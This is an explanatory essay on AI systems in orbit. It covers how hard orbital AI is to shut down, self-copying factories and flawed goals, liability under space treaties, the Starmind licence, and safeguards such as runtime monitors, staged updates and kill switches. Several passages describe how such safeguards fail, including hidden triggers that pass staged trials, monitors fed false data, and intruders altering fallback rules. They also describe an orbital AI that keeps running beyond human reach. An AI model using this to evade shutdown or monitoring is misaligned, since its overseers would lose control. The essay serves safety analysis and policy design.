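Collisions are the main lasting harm that an AI system could cause without any link to Earth. A hijacked Starlink might cause several a day, by the earlier rough estimate, and debris near the top of Starmind's altitude range would stay in orbit for centuries. But the debris would also threaten the AI's own satellites, so a system trying to keep running would have a reason to avoid collisions.

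### Compared with a data centre on Earth

TechRadar's *The moment infrastructure moves to orbit, that assumption disappears* interviews Kumar Sokka, head of Acre, who says that a repair that takes four hours on the ground could take three to six months in orbit. Acre sells physical security for buildings, but his basic point that nobody can walk up to a satellite is hard to dispute.

| Task | On Earth | In orbit |
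|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Staff, the power company or police can do it on site | Needs a command or a built-in timer |
| Inspect the hardware | Usually possible within hours or days | Not practical |
| Block new parts | Difficult, because they come by many routes | Easier, because they all need a rocket |
| Destroy it by force | Possible, but may kill people nearby | Possible for a few satellites, but very costly for thousands |
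| Steal the AI model | Insiders and intruders can reach the machines | Harder, except through the ground network |

Better protection against theft can make oversight harder. Forethought sees an advantage in satellites having no staff on board who could copy a valuable model. But this also means that no technician is there to notice strange behavior and shut the model down. Forethought suggests that a company could train a model in space, or upload it once, and never send it back down. This would make theft harder, but if the only copy were in orbit, inspectors on Earth could not examine it directly.

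An AI system on Earth may be easier to switch off than one in space, but it can still be difficult. A large data centre may have its own gas turbines and batteries, and the system could be running in ten countries at once. Its owner might also hesitate to switch it off because customers depend on it.

Such hesitation could last longer in orbit if ownership crossed borders. One country might license the satellites while a company in another owned the AI model and a dozen more hosted ground stations. JURIST calls such data centres "Legal Ghost Ships" beyond the reach of any court. The label fits Starmind less well than it would fit data centres whose owner deliberately sought out a lenient government, a possibility Forethought also raises. An American company would run Starmind under an American licence, and the United States would have a legal duty to supervise it.

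With present technology, an AI system in orbit would take longer to shut down than one on Earth, but people could still stop it because every replacement satellite comes from Earth. That would change if machines in space could build the replacements. The lunar factory that Musk wants would be a step in that direction, though at first it would still need many parts from Earth.

### Machines that build copies of themselves

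In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann studied how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. The difficulty is that it seems to need a plan of itself that includes a plan of the plan, and so on without end. He avoided this by having the machine both follow the plan and copy it, which takes three parts:

1. A constructor reads the plan and builds the machine it describes.
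2. A copier duplicates the plan without interpreting it.
3. A controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and starts it.

If the plan describes the constructor, copier and controller, the new machine can do everything the old one could. Biologists later discovered that cells use DNA in much the same two ways. Other researchers applied the idea to spaceflight with the "von Neumann probe", which would fly to another star, mine material there and build copies of itself that fly on to further stars.

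In 1980 a NASA summer study, later published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, described a self-replicating factory for the Moon. Rockets would land a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Its robots would dig up lunar soil, extract metals and other materials, make parts and assemble a second factory in about a year. If every factory did the same, the number after *t* years would be:

factories = 2^*t*

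There would be 32 factories after five years, 1,024 after ten and about a million after twenty, with a total mass of about 100 million tonnes. If each factory used 2 megawatts, the sunlight falling on the Moon could power at most 6.5 billion of them. At this rate, they would reach that limit in the 33rd year.

Acting early would matter because, at the same growth rate, people would have only 32 factories to shut down after five years. If they waited twenty years and then destroyed 999 of every 1,000, the surviving factories would restore the old number in about ten years.

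No such factory exists, because nobody has built a machine that can make all of its own parts from raw material. Some 3D printers can print many of their own plastic pieces, but people still have to supply the motors and electronics and assemble the printers. Computer chips are probably the hardest part to make, since they require extremely pure materials and some of the world's most complex equipment. The NASA team expected early factories to import a small share of their parts. If that share were 4%, each copy would need 4 tonnes from Earth, and the half a million copies built in the 20th year would need about 2 million tonnes. Anyone who controlled the rockets could stop the growth by not launching them.

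### Copying errors and wrong goals

The best-known warning about such machines came from a debate over whether alien civilisations exist. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that an advanced civilisation would have filled the Galaxy with self-replicating probes, and that since we see none, no such civilisation exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983, in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, that probes that kept doubling could eventually consume much of the Galaxy's matter, so any sensible civilisation would refuse to build them and would try to stop others from doing so. Tipler thought that builders could keep their probes under control. The dispute is not evidence about real machines, but it raises the right question, which is whether a limit on copying would still work after being copied billions of times.

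Even if random errors were rare in any one machine, a large population would contain many. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the plan contains a trillion bits and each has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of changing during copying. About one copy in 1,000 would contain an error, so a million copies would include about 1,000 flawed ones. Most errors would do nothing or break the machine. To spread, an error would have to disable the limit on copying and leave everything needed for copying intact.

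A good defence against this is a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole plan that almost always changes if any bit does. A new machine could use it to check its plan before starting and reject a bad one. A 64-bit checksum would miss only about one random error in 18 billion billion. The checking equipment could wear out, but the biologist Axel Kowald argued in 2015 that accumulated errors would be more likely to make a line of probes die out than to make it dangerous.

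A wrong goal is more worrying, because a checksum would help preserve it. Every copy would have the same wrong goal, and none would detect it as a fault. Richards and colleagues imagine robots wiping out a planet's native life while carrying out their task of making it habitable for people. They also foresee unsupervised, self-maintaining robot workforces on asteroids and moons, which could spread such a mistake widely before anyone inspected the results.

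People could order self-copying probes to stop, since radio signals travel faster than any probe. But the machines that obeyed would make no more copies, while any with a broken receiver would keep copying themselves. After many generations, the survivors might all be machines that cannot receive the order. A fixed limit on the number of copies, or a part that only people can supply, would therefore be safer than relying on an order to stop. All of this will remain conjecture at least until somebody builds a factory that can make its own chips.

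### Would settling space make humanity safer?

Supporters of space settlement, including Musk and the late physicist Stephen Hawking, have presented it as insurance, since people elsewhere could survive a disaster that killed everyone on Earth. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settlement would make humanity less safe. He thinks expansion into space has already done so, because rockets can carry nuclear warheads through space to their targets. He expects settlements to become rivals of Earth, to become able to redirect asteroids, and to develop dangerous technologies, including advanced AI, that governments on Earth might want to restrict. He would keep satellites that help people understand and protect the Earth, but give up on large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future.

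In *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that populations scattered across space would eventually drift apart in culture, and perhaps in biology, until they could hardly understand each other's intentions. No government could police them all, since even a radio message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Each population might then arm itself out of fear of the others, and one might attack first.

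Milan Ćirković, who co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, replied in 2019 that Torres's picture of a war of all against all was largely flawed, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Distance also offers some protection, because an attack that takes decades to arrive gains little from surprise if the victim can see it coming. Deudney's historical evidence about missiles shows that rockets made war more dangerous, but it doesn't show that settlements would.

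The insurance argument holds only for disasters that would spare the settlement. Suppose that Earth and a self-sufficient settlement each had a 1% chance per century of losing everyone. If their disasters were independent, the chance of losing both in the same century would be 1 in 10,000. If one in ten of Earth's disasters also reached the settlement, the chance would be about 1 in 900. An asteroid that hit Earth would almost certainly leave a settlement on Mars unharmed. A hostile AI might reach it, because software can travel by radio and the settlement's air supply might run on the same programs used on Earth. A settlement that still needed spare parts from Earth would also die, though more slowly, after almost any of these disasters.

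Both sides could be partly right, because a second home could make extinction less likely while rivalry between worlds made wars that kill billions more likely. How to weigh one against the other is partly a moral question. For the next few decades, space settlements will offer very little protection against extinction, since none is close to surviving alone, and rivalry between worlds is equally far off.

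Waiting may not be realistic. *Space governance*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns that a serious delay might need more international agreement than is feasible, because companies and governments have strong reasons to press ahead. It sees more promise in deciding early how to settle property disputes and restrict weapons.

### Who would control the resources of space

Recent work on advanced AI makes the question of property look more urgent. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and lists races to seize resources beyond Earth among the challenges this would bring. Industry in space lacks capable robots more than anything else, so such rapid progress could make mines and factories there a near prospect.

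Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* explains how a country or company could turn a lead in technology that might have lasted only a few years into a permanent lead in energy and industry. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The leader could claim some of the rest, use the energy to build more equipment and outgrow everyone else.

One objection is that the contest would be decided on Earth. In a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a commenter guessed that industry on Earth still has so much room to grow that explosive growth would give somebody a decisive advantage before they needed to leave the planet. A respondent accepted much of this argument but suggested that the first to industrialise space might be able to shut others out or defend what it had taken. A Forethought podcast discusses other possible advantages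 of moving first, such as securing scarce orbital slots and having more chances to improve designs, and whether a lead in space could compensate the United States if China pulled ahead on Earth. According to the podcast, this possibility might shape a bargain between the two countries even if no race took place.

These arguments all assume very rapid growth, and a permanent lead would probably require factories that can largely copy themselves. They also assume that rivals would not respond. A country that saw another gaining a permanent lead might attack launch sites or ground stations while it still could, so the race could be dangerous well before anyone won it.

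A smaller concentration of power is already possible. According to Forethought, Starship is the only rocket on course to make large orbital data centres affordable soon, with competitors perhaps three to five years behind. Its maker, SpaceX, also develops advanced AI, having taken over xAI. Forethought expects that a fully reusable Starship would make SpaceX the only company able to launch heavy loads cheaply for several years, during which it could secure orbits and suppliers that rivals would struggle to match later. The US government still has some control over the pace of launches. When Forethought published its analysis in May 2026, site approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration limited Starship to 145 launches a year, which Forethought estimates would carry only about half a gigawatt of computing into orbit.

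## Who answers for AI in space, and which safeguards exist

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, governments are responsible for what their companies do in space, even if a company's software made the decision. The Liability Convention of 1972 adds rules on compensation. Neither treaty mentions AI, and the Convention doesn't define fault, so it is unclear who would pay if an AI system made a fatal mistake in orbit.

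### A collision and a death

Suppose an American company and a French company each let a machine-learning program steer their satellites. Two of the satellites, one from each company, are about to pass very close to each other. Each program predicts, from past passes, that the other satellite will move, so neither moves and they collide. A fragment later punctures China's Tiangong station and kills an astronaut.

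The treaties apply to this case in four steps:

1. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each government responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision". Neither government can excuse itself by saying that a private program made the choice.
2. Article IX requires countries to act with "due regard" to each other's interests, and to consult before doing anything that could cause harmful interference. China could argue that two programs guessing at each other's moves, with no agreement on who gives way, falls short of this.
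3. Article VII makes the launching state liable for damage. The Liability Convention defines this as any state that launches an object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. If the French satellite took off from Florida, the United States would be a launching state for both satellites.
4. Under the Convention, a state pays for damage in space only if it, or somebody it is responsible for, was at fault. If the fragment had instead killed someone on the ground in China, the launching states would have to pay without any proof of fault.

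If China proved fault on either side, the Convention appears to let it claim the full amount from either state without working out which program was more to blame. The two states would then divide the cost according to their share of the fault, or equally if nobody could establish the shares.

The Convention doesn't cover harm that a launching state causes to its own citizens, so the family of an American astronaut killed by an American satellite would have to rely on American law. The partners in the International Space Station have also largely waived claims against each other.

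Only governments and international organisations can bring claims under the Convention. If a year of negotiations does not settle a claim, either side can ask for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed. The best-known claim followed the crash of Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars and accepted 3 million. Canada did not need to prove fault because the damage was on the ground. Neither the United States nor Russia made a claim under the Convention after their satellites collided in 2009, so there is still no ruling on what counts as fault in orbit.

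### Why fault is hard to prove

Lawyers usually judge fault by comparing what someone did with what a careful person would have done. Satellite operators don't agree on what a careful operator does, and Starlink moves its satellites to avoid collisions at far lower levels of risk than most of the industry. If a risk falls between two operators' thresholds for moving, staying on course would be normal practice for one but would break the other's own rule. A collision can happen without anyone being at fault, because a risk small enough for a careful operator to accept can still end in a collision.

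Governments have already disagreed about this. In December 2021, China told the UN that its Tiangong space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites, and it reminded the United States of its responsibility for American companies. The United States replied that the risk had been too low to require an emergency warning.

A learned program makes fault harder to prove because it contains no written rule that investigators could judge reasonable or unreasonable. Confirming that it predicted the wrong move wouldn't show whether a careful engineer should have foreseen the error.

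Several companies may also share the blame. A lawyer's article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, describes a satellite whose maker, AI developer, launch company and operator are in different countries. The treaties already name governments as defendants, so the article overstates the problem when it warns of a collision with "no obvious defendant". The chain of companies would matter more once a government had paid and was trying to recover the money.

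China's best chance would probably be to focus on decisions people made before the collision. It could ask whether the companies shared their planned paths, whether they tested their programs against other operators' software, and whether either government checked. Richards and colleagues recommend keeping accessible logs of a system's data and decisions, which would help answer such questions. But the companies would hold the logs, and the Convention gives China no power to demand them.

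No country owns the space above it, and under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty a satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, much like a ship on the high seas. The Mondaq article is therefore misleading when it also argues that AI in orbit escapes ordinary law because a satellite crosses every jurisdiction on Earth every 90 to 120 minutes. The article is more convincing about the difficulty of inspection, since an auditor can't visit a satellite. One of its suggestions is remote attestation, in which a computer sends a coded proof of which software it is running. This would reveal an unauthorised change, but it wouldn't show that the authorised software was safe.

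### What the ban on orbital weapons leaves open

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It would therefore forbid the nuclear anti-satellite weapon that US officials say Russia is developing. In April 2024, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

The ban doesn't cover conventional weapons in orbit, such as missile interceptors, lasers and satellites built to ram others. It also doesn't cover missiles that only pass through space on their way to a target. Article IV is stricter about the Moon and other celestial bodies, where it forbids military bases and weapons tests.

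The treaty doesn't regulate who or what decides to fire. Article IV would allow a constellation of interceptors that fired without human approval, although using it could violate other law, such as the UN Charter's limits on the use of force. Article IV would also allow a computing satellite that chose targets for weapons on the ground.

### What the Starmind licence requires

Governments supervise companies mainly through licences. SpaceX's licence for up to a million Starmind satellites is the first that the United States has granted for an orbital data centre network, so its conditions may influence those of later licences.

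The satellites would fly in six altitude bands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two bands below 600 km. Before launching anything into the four bands from 686 km upward, SpaceX must apply to modify its licence and submit a final debris plan.

The main dispute is over how to dispose of old satellites. The FCC normally requires a satellite in low orbit to re-enter the atmosphere within five years of finishing its mission. SpaceX wants the option of moving some higher satellites to disposal orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the Sun. *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that SpaceX submitted results from high-speed impact tests. It argued that the light solar panels should produce very little debris, and that the batteries, engines and other dense parts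 were the main hazard. The FCC found the evidence insufficient and postponed its decision.

According to the same report, 998,240 of the satellites would be in the four higher bands. If that is correct, only about 1,760 of the million could fly without further approval, and SpaceX could not meet its deadline of 100,000 satellites by 2035 until the FCC accepted the new plan. This would give the FCC a lot of influence over the design. But SpaceX loses the authorisation if it misses a deadline, so it would have a strong reason to press for a quick decision.

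SpaceX must also report to the FCC every six months. According to Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites*, the reports must include close approaches, how often satellites changed course, and separate counts of satellites that stopped working and satellites that re-entered. These numbers could expose a slow problem. For example, if close approaches rose while manoeuvres fell, the steering software might have learned to dodge too rarely. But six months is far too long to wait to catch a bad update. None of the conditions that GeekRadar and Qazinform describe requires SpaceX to test its steering software in a particular way.

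Amazon's satellite company, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to reject the application. According to the Los Angeles Times, the concerns included collisions, satellites that fail before disposal, and casualties. SpaceX promised to release its satellites at low altitude and check that they work before raising them. This would keep satellites that are faulty from the start out of orbits where they would stay for a long time, but it can't prevent later failures.

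The astronomers also wanted the licence to require formal coordination to protect telescopes. The FCC replied that SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation was enough, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars*. Conley reports in *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* that environmental groups objected that the FCC had approved the plan without the environmental review they say US law requires. FCC chairman Brendan Carr presented the approval as a step toward American leadership in AI, which doesn't answer that objection.

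The FCC was more cautious in January 2026, when it approved 7,500 more second-generation Starlink satellites but not SpaceX's full request. It said the satellites were still largely unproven in orbit and made further expansion depend partly on their performance, according to Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites*. Starmind's satellites are even less proven. The FCC could apply the same approach to their software by letting SpaceX launch the next few thousand satellites only after the first thousand had flown for a year without a widespread loss of control.

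Other countries have little say in such decisions. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones. Canada could ask the United States for consultations under Article IX, but it cannot block the licence.

### Europe and the United Nations

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. It would set safety rules for any operator that provides space services in the EU, including foreign companies such as SpaceX. Operators would need a collision-avoidance service, and large constellations would face stricter requirements. The rules cover debris, cybersecurity and environmental harm, with little specifically about AI. Under the Commission's proposal, they would not take effect until 2030.

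No UN treaty specifically covers AI in space. In 2019, the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space adopted 21 guidelines that encourage countries to share orbital data and check for close approaches, among other things. The guidelines are voluntary, but China could cite them in the collision example as evidence of what a careful operator does. The committee has more than 100 member states and works by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. A separate UN working group on preventing an arms race in space is due to continue until 2028. Binding international rules on AI in space are therefore unlikely within the next few years, and most protection will have to come from national licences and spacecraft design.

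### Monitors, staged updates and people

A runtime monitor is a small, simple program that supervises a complicated one and takes over before it can do something unsafe. Suppose a learned program is steering a cargo ship toward a space station. The ship approaches at speed *v* and can brake at a rate *a*, the monitor takes *t* seconds to react, and engineers want a safety margin *m*. The monitor lets the learned program steer only while:

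distance to the station > *v*²/(2*a*) + *vt* + *m*

The right-hand side is the distance the ship needs to stop, plus the margin. With braking of 0.02 m/s², a two-second delay and a 10 m margin, a ship approaching at 1 m/s needs 37 m, and one approaching at 2 m/s needs 114 m. If the ship is still approaching at 2 m/s under the learned program's control when it is 114 m away, the monitor applies the brakes.

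Engineers can prove that this rule prevents a collision as long as the sensors and thrusters work. Proving the same for a large neural network would be far harder. The US Air Force has used a similar safeguard on F-16 fighters since 2014. It takes control only if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

A monitor fails if its measurements are wrong, as they were on the DART spacecraft, which collided with its target in 2005. It also needs a safe action to fall back on, which a lander running low on fuel may not have. Engineers have to test the fallback as thoroughly as the main program, because the Hitomi satellite was finally destroyed by its own emergency mode.

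Staged updates limit how many satellites one mistake can reach. An operator sends new software to a small batch, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. The length of the wait depends on how rare the fault is. If each satellite has a chance *p* of failing per day, a batch of *n* satellites has about a 95% chance of revealing the fault after:

days = 3/(*n* × *p*)

If a fault occurs in each satellite about once every 1,000 days, operators would have to watch a batch of 110 satellites, or 1% of Starlink, for about 27 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With a batch of ten, they would have to watch for 300 days.

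This method can miss faults that appear only under particular conditions, such as a solar storm or an attacker's hidden trigger. Every satellite could pass the trial and then fail on the same day months later. An operator could prevent this by permanently running a different program on some satellites, but it would then have to maintain and test both programs.

An independent alarm, with its own sensor and power supply, helps when the main software misreads or hides a danger, as in the earlier example of rising carbon dioxide. It can't detect anything its designers didn't think to measure, and it doesn't help if the crew has silenced it.

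Richards and colleagues propose matching the level of human oversight to the risk. People would supervise a new system closely, relax supervision as it proved reliable, and intervene when it faced an unfamiliar choice or a conflict between the mission and human safety. This approach suits tasks that satellites repeat often. If every Starlink avoidance manoeuvre went as planned for three days, engineers could rule out an execution error rate above one in 1,000. They still would not know from this whether the software had chosen the right close approaches to avoid.

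Mars landings are too rare for a program to earn that trust, and too fast for anyone on Earth to supervise. Under the proposal, they would therefore need the most oversight, but only a trained crew on board could provide it. People are more useful for slower decisions, such as approving an update, where they may notice that a program has the wrong goal.

Staged updates would not have saved any of the single spacecraft in the earlier accidents. The table gives a rough judgement of how the other safeguards might have changed three of those accidents.

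| Accident | Monitor using the main software's data | Monitor or alarm with its own sensor | Person able to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART hits its target (2005) | No help | Could have stopped the approach | Needed a command link |
| Hitomi spins apart (2016) | No help | Could have revealed the false rotation | Could have acted during a radio contact |
| Nauka fires its thrusters while docked (2021) | Probably no help | Could have blocked the firing | Needed a switch on the station |

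An independent sensor would have helped in all three cases. It adds weight and cost, but much less than a second spacecraft.

### Shutdown switches, a registry and lethal AI

In 2021, NASA published a framework for the ethical use of AI with six principles: AI should be scientifically and technically robust, explainable and transparent, secure and safe, accountable, fair, and human-centric and beneficial to society. Richards and colleagues want to turn it into an international standard that also covers military uses, because NASA's version covers only civilian ones. The principles are hard to object to, but they don't specify what engineers should build. Their article also includes more specific proposals, which are easier to assess.

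One proposal is a kill switch that shuts the whole system down after a major security breach. Shutting down a data centre this way may do little harm, but satellites have to keep manoeuvring to avoid collisions. If Starlink's flight software stopped for a day, its satellites would miss more than 1,000 planned manoeuvres.

Whether to use the switch depends on what has gone wrong. If an intruder were aiming a hijacked Starlink at other objects, shutting it down would cut collisions to about a twelfth, going by the earlier estimates. But if the fault were only in the AI that serves customers, stopping the flight software would create a new danger.

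A better design would have two switches. One would cut power to the customers' AI, and the other would replace a learned steering program with a simple written rule, so the satellite could still avoid collisions. Satellites could also store planned engine burns for close passes predicted over the next day or two. Elsewhere in the article, Richards and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI system should fall back on cautious written rules if, for example, a solar flare disrupts its positioning. The second switch would fail if an intruder had also altered the simple rule, so that rule should be stored in memory that no radio command can change.

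They also propose a "living registry" of AI capabilities judged adequate for use in space, with regular independent audits. Countries already register their satellites with the UN, but they must give only basic facts such as the orbit and general function. A registry of software could show that five operators were using the same collision forecaster, so all five could fix a flaw that one of them found. Aviation authorities do something similar when they order repairs to every aircraft of one type. However, governments would probably leave out military satellites, and a public list of shared software would help attackers choose targets. The registry would need a confidential section and would have to keep up with operators that change their software often.

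The article's firmest proposal is that people should always keep a medium or high level of control where AI could kill, in life support and in weapons. This is too broad for life support. If a habitat springs a leak at night, software should close the hatch to the damaged room without waiting for approval, even though this could trap somebody inside. A narrower limit would let software restore air and seal leaks, but require a person's approval before it deliberately shut off the air to an occupied room for any other reason.

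For weapons, the article suggests borrowing from a US Defense Department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is vague enough that a commander who turned on automatic firing for a week might claim to have met the requirement, even if nobody reviewed the individual shots. Requiring a person to approve each shot would prevent this, but governments that want orbital interceptors have a reason to refuse, because waiting for approval would delay firing. The rule would also be difficult to verify. Other countries could count the interceptors with telescopes and radar, but they couldn't tell whether a person had to approve each shot.
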